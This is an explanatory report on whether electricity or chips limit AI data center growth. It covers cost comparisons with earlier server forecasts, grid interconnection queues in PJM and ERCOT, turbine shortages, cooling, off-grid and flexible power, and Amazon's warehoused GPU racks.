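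If scarcer power tripled the price of electricity, hardware would still cost more than three times as much as electricity. But if electricity prices rose 5 percent a year faster than inflation, the 37-year estimate would fall to about 21 years.

A shortage of power could also push chip prices up. A developer with a fixed grid connection can earn more from it by installing more efficient chips, so it should be willing to pay more for them. A chipmaker with few competitors can then raise its prices. Spending on chips would then rise along with spending on electricity, and the ratio between the two might hardly change.

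Even several of these changes together might not make electricity the larger cost. If Nvidia sold its GPUs at cost, the hardware lasted seven years and electricity tripled in price, electricity would cost about $1.8 billion a year and hardware about $2.3 billion.

Altman's forecast that the cost of intelligence will approach the cost of electricity relies on automating data center production. Automated factories might make chips ten times cheaper per watt, but they might also make electricity cheaper by lowering the cost of solar panels, turbines and transformers. The forecast therefore holds only if automation cuts the price of chips by much more than the price of electricity.

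### The same forecast for ordinary servers

Luiz André Barroso predicted this crossover in *The Price of Performance* (2005), which compared three generations of servers at Google, where he worked. Performance per dollar had risen, but performance per watt had stayed roughly flat, so power use had grown about as fast as performance.

Barroso took a typical $3,000 server that drew 200 watts on average and doubled the power to account for cooling and electrical losses. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity would cost more than 40 percent of the server's purchase price. If performance and power use both grew by 50 percent a year while the price of a server stayed the same, then within just over two years, new servers would cost more to power over four years than to buy. Barroso imagined power companies giving away computers to customers who signed long electricity contracts.

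In 2007, Christian Belady made a more definite prediction in the magazine Electronics Cooling that energy would cost more than servers by 2008. Over eight years, server performance per dollar had risen 75-fold, or 72 percent a year, and performance per watt had risen 16-fold, or 41 percent a year. Performance per watt was improving about as fast as it does for AI chips now, but performance per dollar was improving much faster, so the ratio of energy cost to hardware cost grew by about 21 percent a year.

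The ratio of electricity cost to server price also started much closer to one. Belady's example was a $4,000 server drawing 500 watts, with a PUE of 2 and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Three years of electricity cost $2,628, about two-thirds of the server's price. If the ratio grew 21 percent a year, the two costs would be equal in a little over two years.

James Hamilton, then an engineer at Microsoft, responded to the common belief that power was already the largest cost in a data center. His blog post *Cost of Power in Large-Scale Data Centers*, on Perspectives, expressed every expense as a monthly payment. *Where Does the Power Go and What to do About it?* (Hamilton, 2008) gave the results for a site with about 50,000 servers: $3.0 million a month for servers, $1.3 million for power and cooling equipment, and $1.0 million for electricity.

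| Model | Hardware price per watt | PUE | Electricity cost per dollar of hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barroso, 2005 | $10 | 2 | 42 cents |
| Belady, 2007 | $8 | 2 | 66 cents |
| Hamilton, 2008 | $7 | 1.7 | 35 cents |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $24 | 1.14 | 10 cents |

The prices are in each year's dollars, and the models use different lifetimes and financing costs, so small differences in their results mean little. The gap between the server models and the AI model is too large to be explained this way. A watt of AI hardware costs about twice as much per year as a watt of Belady's server, while its electricity costs about a third as much, mainly because data centers waste less power on cooling and the AI model assumes that machines don't always run at full power.

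Hamilton did think power already was, or soon would be, the largest cost once the cost of power and cooling equipment was added to the electricity bill. He called this sum the "fully burdened" cost of power. At $2.3 million a month, it was nearly four-fifths of the cost of the servers.

Part of his argument was that infrastructure costs were flat or rising while servers did more work per dollar. This overlooked that more efficient servers also do more work with each watt of infrastructure. In an example from his own slides, a low-power server handled 3.7 times as many requests per dollar as a conventional one, and 3.9 times as many per watt. Its price per watt was almost the same, so switching to it would barely have changed power's share of the cost.

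By 2010, servers accounted for 57 percent of data center costs in Hamilton's updated model, according to *Hamilton: Servers Dominate Data Center Costs* (Miller, 2010). Networking accounted for 8 percent and power distribution and cooling for 18 percent, which left at most 17 percent for electricity.

The prediction is easiest to defend for AI if the cost of electricity includes the equipment that delivers it and removes its heat. Together these cost roughly $2 billion a year at Epoch AI's site, about a third of the annual charge for hardware. The two costs would be equal if the price of hardware fell to about $8 per watt, roughly the price of Belady's server. With price-performance improving by 49 percent a year and energy efficiency by 40 percent, the price would take about 17 years to fall that far.

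### Why the server forecasts failed

Chip designers found a way to improve efficiency much faster. They had been speeding up processors by raising their clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, but this used a lot of power. Around 2005 they began putting several slower processors, or cores, on one chip. Barroso had recommended this as the best, and perhaps only, chance of avoiding the outcome he forecast. He cited a two-core AMD chip that performed about 1.8 times as well as the single-core version for less than 7 percent more power.

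Koomey and colleagues found that in one line of Hewlett-Packard servers, performance per watt at full load grew at a rate that would double it in 5.7 years between 2001 and 2004, then doubled about once a year until 2009. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the maximum power of a server in its computing clusters fell between 2006 and 2009. Price-performance still improved faster than efficiency in every case for which they had prices, so watts per dollar kept growing, though slowly in the later cases. For another Hewlett-Packard server, the doubling time for watts per dollar was 14 to 18 years. Koomey and colleagues warned that their evidence was largely anecdotal and that manufacturers might have published results only for their most efficient machines.

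Rising power use helped cause this improvement. Barroso wrote that chipmakers adopted multiple cores because their chips were getting too hot to cool cheaply, and Koomey and colleagues describe a strong industry effort to save power in the following years. AI chips would probably become more efficient for the same reason if electricity became a larger part of their cost, because buyers would pay more for efficient designs and chipmakers would put more work into them. This would stop only when designers ran out of ways to save power, so a physical limit on efficiency is a better reason to expect electricity to become the larger cost than a falling price per operation is.

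## How does a data center get its power, and how long does it take?

A data center can wait up to seven years for full grid service in northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. A developer that installs its own gas turbines can have power within months, at a higher price. Some developers do both, or connect to the grid sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is strained.

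### From request to power

In much of the United States, a regional grid operator decides what may connect to the high-voltage network, and the local utility builds the lines. PJM, the largest operator, covers 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. ERCOT covers most of Texas. Electricity spreads over all available lines, so a new user can overload a line many miles away. Operators therefore study every large project before it connects.

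Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes a similar process at every major grid:

1. The developer asks to connect a certain number of megawatts at a certain place.
2. The operator carries out a system impact study. It adds the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand, looks for equipment that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrades.
3. The developer sees the estimate and decides whether to go on. Almost 40 percent of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
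4. The operator works out how to attach the project physically to the grid and gives the developer a second quote.
5. The developer signs an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts building the upgrades.
6. The utility switches the connection on, which engineers call energization.

The first four steps, from request to signed agreement, took a median of 34 months for projects that signed in 2023. Most of the construction was still to come.

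### Why the queues clog

Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) calls the lists of power plants going through these studies "interconnection queues." Operators have generally taken projects in the order they arrived, and a place in line has cost very little, so a developer who doesn't know where power will be available can ask for it in several places and keep only the best offer. Others ask before they have any customers. According to Works in Progress, developers withdrew 72 percent of the requests they had made since 2000. Projects that are ready to build wait behind the others, and longer waits give developers a reason to file even earlier.

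Withdrawals also invalidate the studies of projects further back in line. If the first project needs a new substation, the operator studies the second on the assumption that the substation will exist. If the first developer then drops out, nobody builds the substation, and the operator has to study the second project again. The second project's upgrade costs can then be much higher. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242-megawatt wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million when the project was already running.

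Operators now ask for larger deposits and proof that the developer has land. They also study projects in clusters, so that a single withdrawal changes the results less and several projects share the cost of a big upgrade. Works in Progress argues that these changes leave the main flaw in place, and proposes that developers bid for a faster study. Their bids would reflect what only they know, such as whether the neighbors are likely to object. Bidding would probably also favor AI companies, which can pay more than almost anyone else to save a few months.

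### Power plants and large users wait in separate queues

The national backlog of about 2,000 GW often reported in the news consists of power plants and batteries waiting to connect to the grid. Data centers wait in separate queues for large users. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) takes the national figure from Berkeley Lab and adds that developers had built only 13 percent of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020.

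American power plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from request to commercial operation, according to Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) gives the same figure. In 2005 the median was under 20 months.

The queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid has been shrinking, but not necessarily because plants are connecting quickly. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM's queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), but PJM had stopped taking new requests in 2022 while it worked through the old ones. In the first round under its new rules, 715 projects with more than 200 GW of capacity qualified for study.

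How long large users wait for power depends heavily on location. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the think tank CSIS, puts the wait in northern Virginia at seven years. *From Chips to Grids* (Nowicka, 2026) reports that new sites in Europe's main data center markets (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) wait seven to ten years on average, and up to 13 in the most congested areas. An executive at the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that American developers typically ask for power within two years, and predicted that 50 to 60 percent of projects would be late.

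### The Texas backlog

In Texas, large users have requested far more power than any plausible demand. ERCOT (2026) counted 438 GW of requests by mid-2026, nearly 90 percent of them from data centers. Governor Greg Abbott put the total at 474 GW in an August letter, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). ERCOT's record demand, set in July 2026, was 91 GW. The data center requests alone equal about 14 times the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025.

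A company could join the queue just by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quotes James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, who blamed speculation by developers for the overstated queues. Only 3.9 GW of the requested load, under 1 percent, was operating in March 2026, according to lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, an anonymous compilation of ERCOT's slides. That percentage makes the queue look worse than it is, because most of the requests were less than a year old; data centers were asking for only 143.5 GW in October 2025.

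ERCOT used to study these requests one at a time and kept having to redo the studies. In June 2026 it switched to studying them in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. Projects that had already passed the earlier studies keep their allocation. ERCOT studies the less advanced ones together and may give them all, some or none of the power they asked for. All other projects wait for a later batch. Developers also have to post financial security and prove that they control their land, which should remove many speculative requests.

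Even under this faster process, a developer that applied by the July 2026 deadline would wait more than a year to learn which grid upgrades its project depends on. ERCOT planned to tell each Batch Zero user in spring 2027 how much power it would get, and to publish the final list of upgrades that fall.

Those dates may slip. On August 3, Abbott paused new data center connections until ERCOT had audited the applicants, which ERCOT aims to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Oncor, the utility around Dallas, had 293 GW of data center requests at the end of September but entered only 45 GW of load into Batch Zero. ERCOT's decisions on that 45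 GW also depend on the audit.

### The price of a shortage

A connected data center still needs power plants to supply it, and the five-year queue delays new ones. PJM puts a price on the shortage through an auction, in which it pays power plants, and customers willing to cut their use, for promising to be available in a future year. Power plants receive this money on top of what they earn from selling electricity.

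The cost of these promises rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single auction, by Works in Progress' account. The jump came in 2024, when the price per megawatt rose ninefold, as Energy Central's *PJM's Market Design, Leadership Questioned After Recent Capacity Auction* recounts. Each of the three auctions since then has ended at a price cap. In the latest, in July 2026, PJM (2026) bought 138,318 MW at $325 per megawatt per day:

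138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $16.4 billion

PJM (2025) reported the same total for the auction before it. In July 2026, PJM was still 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, the amount it needs to keep expected shortages to one in ten years. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 525 MW. PJM still expects a reserve of 14.7 percent, so blackouts aren't certain, but the shortfall leaves less spare capacity for a hot summer or a broken plant. PJM has scheduled the next auction for December 2026.

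Growing demand and slow construction both contributed. Joe Bowring, who heads the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, attributed $6.3 billion of the latest bill to planned data centers, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*. Works in Progress reports that the $14.7 billion bill would have been 63 percent lower if PJM had connected 30 percent of the renewable projects that had been waiting five years or more.

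High capacity prices do little to discourage data centers. Utility Dive quotes an estimate that the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028. At that rate, a 1 GW customer would pay $84 million a year, about 1 percent of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's model site. Bowring complains that all of PJM's customers share the cost, and many of them have much less money to spare.

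### Turbines, transformers and switchgear

A developer with permission to connect, or one that plans to avoid the grid, still has to buy the equipment. Gas turbines are the best-documented shortage. Three companies make about 85 percent of them, and Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) lists their plans:

- GE Vernova expects to build 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028.
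- Siemens plans to go from 17 GW a year in 2024 to 22 GW in 2025 to 2027, and to more than 30 GW by 2028.
- Mitsubishi Heavy plans to double its output over two years.

Epoch AI adds the GE Vernova and Siemens turbine figures together and gets more than 200 GW by 2030, twice what it assumes American AI might need on an aggressive forecast. But the United States provided only 20 to 40 percent of each company's revenue in 2024. If the country gets 30 percent of the turbines, its share of 200 GW would be 60 GW, and grid planners would count on only about 48 GW of that at peak demand. Other American customers want turbines too. Epoch AI argues that AI companies can outbid them, which is plausible because power costs so little compared with chips, but those other customers would then face the shortage.

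The wait for a gas turbine plant depends on its type. In a simple-cycle plant, burning gas spins a turbine and the exhaust heat is wasted. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel but takes longer to build. Epoch AI gives 18 to 24 months from order to operation for smaller simple-cycle plants and 36 to 48 months for larger combined-cycle ones. CSIS was more pessimistic, writing that a project ordering equipment in 2025 was unlikely to be running before 2030. Construction can take as little as a year, but manufacturers had already sold their output past 2028.

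Better Data Center Project found 177 GW of gas plants in developers' plans. GE Vernova and Siemens together would need more than three years to build that much turbine capacity, even at the production rates they are targeting for 2028. Many of the plants will probably open late or not at all.

A site also needs transformers and switchgear, the switches and breakers that cut off a circuit when something goes wrong. A site that generates its own power still needs both, because the power has to reach the racks safely and at the right voltage. Epoch AI writes that building the transformers and transmission lines for a new grid connection can take years, but that the transformer shortage need not be permanent, since manufacturers have supplied far more in the past. Transformers are a small part of a site's cost, so a developer could afford to pay double for early delivery if a factory had a slot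 to sell.

### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, because chips do no mechanical work and only a trace of the energy leaves the building as signals in cables. A site drawing 1 GW therefore has to remove about 1 GW of heat for as long as it runs.

Liquid can carry away a rack's heat in a small space because, for the same rise in temperature, water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air. If the coolant warms by 10 degrees Celsius, a 120-kilowatt rack needs about 10 cubic meters of air per second or about 3 liters of water per second. Liquid cooling also uses less fan power. Because the coolant can be fairly warm, a site in a mild climate can often cool it with outside air and leave its refrigeration off.

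A site that uses liquid cooling still has to get rid of the same amount of heat. Evaporating water is an efficient way to do this, but a site that removed a full gigawatt by evaporation alone would lose about 35,000 cubic meters of water a day, enough to fill 14 Olympic swimming pools. Dry coolers and refrigeration save that water but use more electricity, especially on hot afternoons, when demand on the grid is also often highest.

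A developer in a hot, dry place therefore has to choose between using scarce water and scarce megawatts. If a cooler climate lowered a site's peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.2, the same grid connection would support 17 percent more computing equipment. Cooling rarely rules out a site, but it can greatly reduce how much computing equipment a limited connection supports. Idle chips make the problem worse. Nowicka notes that cooling and power conversion keep running when machines are lightly used, and estimates that clusters shared by many clients typically run at 30 to 40 percent utilization.

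### Gas turbines on the site

xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best-known example of a developer that didn't wait. When it came online in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW. Works in Progress reports that xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site and planned to keep them only as emergency backup once the utility had finished upgrading the connection. That is well above the 280 to 300 MW that Nowicka gives as the site's estimated power capacity in 2025. A site with little grid power needs some spare turbines in case others break down.

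xAI got its turbines quickly because many of them already existed. It rented portable gas generators, which CSIS says cost far more per unit of electricity than a large combined-cycle plant. xAI also ran turbines before it had permits for them, according to Epoch AI, and bought a gas plant overseas to dismantle and ship to the United States.

The extra cost was probably worth paying. At the costs in Epoch AI's model, a finished site with 100 MW of computing equipment wastes about $63 million in capital charges each month it waits for power. Tripling its electricity bill for a year would add $118 million, less than the cost of waiting two months. A developer racing its competitors would pay even more to avoid the delay.

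Other developers can't all do the same, because the number of turbines for rent is limited. A project that needs permanent power also has to consider fuel costs. Small turbines derived from jet engines are quick to install, but they cost over 50 percent more than combined-cycle turbines in a handful of examples that Epoch AI cites from the US Energy Information Administration.

Permanent gas plants are cheaper to run, but the developer again has to wait for equipment. Meta's 2 GW site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will have two combined-cycle plants. ExxonMobil has announced 1.5 GW of gas generation, equipped to capture carbon dioxide, for data centers with no grid connection. Such projects need a gas pipeline nearby, which is partly why so many are in Texas and the Southeast.

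Grid power is more reliable than off-grid generation and, on average, cheaper, so Works in Progress describes going off-grid as a temporary fix. Still, 62 percent of data centers are considering it. ERCOT now lets large users connect to the grid and count their own generators against the grid capacity they need, which makes a large connection easier to get.

### Solar power with batteries

A developer could instead build a private grid of solar panels and batteries, with some gas for cloudy weeks. Epoch AI describes a proposal for many such sites of 100 MW to 1 GW each, with room for more than 1,000 GW in the American Southwest. The proposal's estimate for getting one running is about two years. That looks optimistic, since the stages in the proposal add up to two to four years, with one to two for land and permits and another one to two for construction. A solar farm that joins the public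 grid could take five to seven years.

Land is a bigger problem than the supply of panels. Each gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometers, and because of nights and clouds, Epoch AI counts only a fifth of solar capacity as usable by data centers. By that rule, a data center drawing a steady 1 GW needs 5 GW of panels, which cover about 150 square kilometers, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The sunniest land also tends to be hot and dry, which makes cooling harder. Even if the panels are cheap, the developer has to bear the cost of all 5 GW, plus batteries to last the night and a gas plant that sits idle most of the time. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar.

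### Existing nuclear plants

A nuclear plant runs day and night, which suits a data center. IFP, a think tank, argued in 2024 that part of the output of large existing plants could go to new AI data centers in the near term. A site next to a reactor needs few new power lines. But the reactor was already supplying other customers, who then need power from somewhere else, and the PJM grid is already short of capacity.

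Few closed reactors could reopen, because owners have dismantled too much of the others. CSIS lists Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania (835 MW, due in 2028), Palisades in Michigan (800 MW), and possibly Duane Arnold in Iowa (600 MW). Upgrades to working reactors could add about 3 GW more. Constellation is spending $800 million to gain 135 MW at two plants it owns in Illinois, or about $5.9 billion per gigawatt. That is expensive for a power plant but less than a sixth of the up-front cost of Epoch AI's model site. Together, the reopenings and upgrades could add little more than 5 GW, and CSIS doesn't expect new reactor designs to contribute much until the mid-2030s.

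### Connections that accept cuts

Grids have to be big enough for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. A data center that promises to use less power when demand is highest could therefore connect before the utility has built everything needed to serve it at those times.

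ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already lets power plants connect before all the upgrades are finished if they agree to reduce their output when lines are full. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee says that projects there connect about two years faster than in the rest of the country. Under ERCOT's new rules, large users can also get some of their power early if they let ERCOT reduce their consumption when nearby lines are strained. PJM is preparing a similar arrangement, and Google has agreed to reduce demand at its data centers in Indiana and Tennessee when necessary.

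A study described by Epoch AI estimated how much new demand the existing American grid could accept on these terms. The grid would have room for about 76 GW of data centers if they cut their electricity use by 0.25 percent over a year, and for 126 GW if they cut it by 1 percent.

A cut of 0.25 percent equals switching off completely for 22 hours a year. In the study, sites would spread the cut over about 85 hours, reducing their power by about a quarter on average during those hours. At Epoch AI's model site, losing 0.25 percent of a year would directly cost about $21 million, a small fraction of the cost of waiting one month for power.

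The study's finding and CSIS's statement that the United States has effectively no spare capacity can both be true. CSIS is describing the hours of peak demand, when every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply. The study's finding depends on data centers cutting their use in exactly those hours.

It is less certain whether data centers would do this. Training is easier to interrupt than most industrial work, because developers save their progress regularly and already have to restart when chips fail. But chatbot users won't wait hours for an answer. Nowicka also finds that work is much harder to schedule in clusters shared by many small clients, which she expects to be the most common kind in Europe.

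Epoch AI thinks the 76 GW estimate may be too optimistic, because nobody has tried anything like this at close to 100 GW. If operators connected that many data centers and some of them failed to cut back during a heat wave, the grid would be short of power when it had no reserves. Grid operators therefore want a binding commitment to cut back, which data centers have resisted. PJM proposed letting data centers avoid capacity charges by agreeing to be cut off first in an emergency, with mandatory cuts if too few volunteered. Data centers objected that existing customers faced no such obligation, and utilities argued that PJM had no authority to impose it.

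A national total also doesn't show whether a particular site will get power. A region may have plenty of generating capacity while the one line to the site is full. ERCOT's scheme deals with this by basing cuts on the state of local lines, but the hours a site loses then depend on its location and on who else connects nearby. Nobody can promise that number in advance, so a developer would find it much harder to plan around than 85 hours a year.

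## Is it power or chips that limits AI computing now?

Power and chips are both in short supply, but in different places. In the United States in late 2026, Amazon had chips in storage that it couldn't switch on for lack of power, while it was still competing with other companies to buy more chips. Power shortages probably delay most American projects by months rather than years, but demand is growing so fast that these delays could leave the industry short of power for a long time. China has plenty of power but too few advanced chips.

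### How a small expense can stop a large project

Electricity is about 7 percent of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's model site, but the site can't earn anything without it. When the owner can't buy more electricity, the output lost for lack of it can be worth far more than its price, so its share of the cost can greatly understate its value to the owner.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, models a 100-megawatt American site full of Nvidia's GB200 racks. At full capacity, the site would earn nearly $200 million a month from renting out its GPUs. Even if it drew all 100 MW around the clock, it would earn about $2,700 per megawatt-hour, while electricity in the model costs $75 per megawatt-hour. An owner who already has the chips would do better to pay ten times the usual price for electricity than to leave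 the chips switched off.

A delay costs less if the owner hasn't bought the chips yet, because the owner can postpone that spending too. The Carnegie model mostly deals with this case. It values the site at about $10 billion, which is its lifetime earnings minus its costs, in today's money. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose from various setbacks.

| Setback | Loss of value |
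|---|---|
| Site opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Site opens one year late | $543 million |
| Site opens six months late | $353 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

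By these figures, a developer should accept a permanent doubling of its electricity price if that gets the site running a year sooner. The price would have to rise by about 123 percent, from 7.5 to nearly 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, before the developer lost as much from the increase as from a year's delay. On-site turbines are also worth their cost, because in the model, sites that use them open 12 months earlier than sites that wait for the grid.

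Nearly all of the $543 million comes from getting the money later. The model discounts future cash by 6 percent a year after inflation, and at that rate a one-year delay in receiving $10 billion lowers its present value by $566 million. The six-month figure is more than half the one-year figure because the model counts cash one year at a time, so a small change in timing can shift billions of dollars of chip purchases into the next year.

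The imagined owner is a large cloud company that pays for the site with its own cash. It replaces the chips every four years and runs them at 70 percent utilization. It charges $10 an hour for each GPU at first, and less as better chips appear. The $10 billion covers 12 years of operation plus a final value of eight times average yearly earnings, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the total is sensitive to how they calculated that final value. The opening date is the average of two cases, 18 months with on-site gas power and 30 months with a grid connection.

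The results depend heavily on rents. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5 percent. If the cost of a delay shrinks in proportion to the site's value, a fall in revenue of only about 11 percent would reduce the cost of a year's delay to that of doubling the electricity price.

Rents that low are plausible. In October 2026, one index put the rent for a B200, a GPU of the same generation in an ordinary server, at $6.01 an hour, according to 龙's article *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. At that rent, the Carnegie site would be worth only about $3 billion, and a year's delay would cost less than half as much as doubling the electricity price. The B200 rent is a low benchmark, because GPUs in a GB200 rack rent for more. The cloud company CoreWeave charged $10.50 an hour for them in May. Still, avoiding delays is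 worth more than cheap power only while customers pay high rents.

The model can also understate the cost of a delay, because the owner can't postpone paying for chips that arrive before the power. At Epoch AI's costs, 100 MW of idle equipment wastes about $756 million a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warned in June 2026 that chips could end up in warehouses as companies committed to deliveries further ahead, and by August Amazon had chips in warehouses.

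### Chips waiting for power

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in an autumn 2025 interview that power had become scarcer than GPUs, which sit idle until a building with electricity is ready for them. This account of his remarks comes from a translated Chinese article published by ruima in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*.

CSIS had already called electricity the binding constraint on American computing. It considered access to advanced chips secondary because the big cloud companies couldn't get enough power for the chips they had. But its evidence was mostly developers' behavior, such as xAI's willingness to rent expensive gas generators, and it didn't report how many chips sat idle.

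Amazon's internal emails, which Business Insider obtained in October 2026, are more direct evidence. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that some of Amazon's American sites didn't have enough power to switch on new Nvidia GB300 racks, so it was storing them in warehouses. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth in August and about $3 billion worth a month after that. One Amazon team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them.

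According to a German forum post, *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026), Amazon called storing finished racks "best business practice" and denied that it lacked an overall plan for installing them.

The stored racks are only part of Amazon's expansion. At about $4 million each, $3 billion buys 750 racks, which hold 54,000 GPUs and need roughly 90 MW before cooling. Amazon already operates 13.9 GW of data centers, according to the research firm Cleanview. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in late October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. That is about 190,000 chips a month, presumably including Amazon's own designs. It is unclear how many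 racks were waiting, or for how long.

Morgan Stanley expects a much larger mismatch. It predicts that by 2028, American data center developers will lack about a third of the power needed to run the chips it expects companies to sell. Another Wallstreetcn article, 卜's *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, reports this forecast in its summary of a column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant.

Two other figures in the article are weaker evidence than they seem. Half of the large data center projects announced in 2026 had not started construction, but many were only a few months old. AI companies also held nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in use, but that total presumably includes unfinished buildings, which would exist even if every project were on time.

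Nvidia's actions suggest that its customers don't have enough places to put its chips. It agreed to guarantee $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments to SB Energy, a developer with 8.8 GW of computing projects under contract and no data center in operation. It would have little reason to take on such a large risk if its customers already had enough places. Nvidia has also warned investors that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its results.

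### Chips are scarce too

The racks in Amazon's warehouses are also evidence of a chip shortage. Amazon used to pay for racks only after installing them in a data center. It now takes ownership earlier, and 龙 reports that it does so to keep competitors from getting the hardware. At Epoch AI's recovery factor for servers, keeping $3 billion of racks in storage costs about $60 million a month. Amazon would have no reason to pay that if it could get chips whenever it had power for them.

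The rent for a B200 rose about 40 percent from its low in January 2026 to October. Working chips are therefore scarce, but the shortage could be caused by a lack of either chips or power, since a chip left in a warehouse without power can't be rented.

The market for older chips is better evidence of whether power is the limit. Rich Privorotsky, a Goldman Sachs trader, wrote in October that even Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, still earned a good rent. If only power were in short supply, owners would do better to replace their A100s with new chips, which do far more work per watt, as the research firm BloombergNEF recommends. A100s are still on the market, which suggests that owners can't get enough new chips or that their buildings can't take them. A hall built for air cooling needs major work before it can house liquid-cooled racks.

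It is harder to tell which part of the chip supply chain is limiting production. A finished AI chip combines a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins them, so a shortage of any one limits output.

Prices give mixed evidence of a memory shortage. Memory is a large part of the cost of Nvidia's newest racks, but the Rubin Ultra rack's high-bandwidth memory would cost more mainly because the rack would contain more of it. Nvidia's high margin is consistent with a shortage of its chips, though a company with few competitors could charge that much even without a shortage.

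### Will the power shortage last?

Seevers, Tofsky and McConathy (2026) argued in the Goldman Sachs paper *Investing in the Architecture of AI's Future* that AI agents that run all the time were turning the AI race into a competition for physical infrastructure, including power, grid equipment and cooling. As Fortune (2026) summarizes their argument, companies that supply this infrastructure earn about 10 percent of AI profits but account for "100% of the chokepoints."

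The 100 percent figure is not a measurement. Chip designers, memory makers and chip manufacturers earn the other 90 percent of the profits, partly because buyers compete for their products, which suggests that chips are at least partly a chokepoint. Goldman also has an interest in the argument because it invests in this kind of infrastructure.

Mills (2026) reports in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* that Jason Tofsky, one of the three, called power "probably the forever bottleneck" in October. Goldman had counted 86 projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed since January, and it linked 76 of them, nearly nine in ten, directly to local opposition. More turbines alone would not have prevented those cancellations and delays. Goldman also cites a median wait of five years for a grid connection, but that figure appears to be for power plants, not data centers.

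Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power shortages would probably add months, but not years, to construction times. It assumed that American AI data centers might need 100 GW by 2030, and added up the possible supply from new gas plants, solar power and spare capacity on the existing grid. AI companies could afford all of these sources because power costs them little compared with chips.

Epoch AI also concluded that American power capacity had stopped growing because Americans hadn't needed much more power. Many people instead blame regulation for making power plants too hard to build. But electricity prices hadn't risen faster than inflation, as they should have if demand had been running ahead of supply.

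That explains the past reasonably well, but it doesn't show that the country can expand quickly now. CSIS points out that the capacity available at peak demand has not grown since 2010, even though total rated capacity rose by 172 GW. Solar and wind plants replaced coal, and PJM counts only 13 percent of a solar plant's rated capacity and 34 percent of an onshore wind farm's as available at peak, compared with 84 percent for coal. AI's growth therefore began with little spare capacity at peak hours. ruima reports that utilities are also reluctant to sign very large contracts in case AI demand collapses, and that Altman has said big buyers hesitate too, because a cheaper source of power might appear.

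Epoch AI and Goldman could both be right, because a short delay on each project can cause a lasting shortage. If the amount of power developers want doubles every year and every project opens six months late, developers always have only the power they wanted six months earlier. That is 1/√2, or 71 percent, of what they want now, so they are always 29 percent short even though no project is more than six months late.

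With the same growth, a delay of about seven months would produce the one-third gap that Morgan Stanley forecasts. If demand grew by 50 percent a year, a one-year delay would produce the same gap. Slower growth would shrink the shortage even if projects were built no faster.

Amazon fits this pattern. In 2023, its cloud division told chief executive Andy Jassy that its capacity shortage would be over by 2027, but the company now expects demand to exceed capacity that year too. The shortage hasn't stopped Amazon from expanding. The division's sales grew 39.3 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, its fastest growth in nearly five years.

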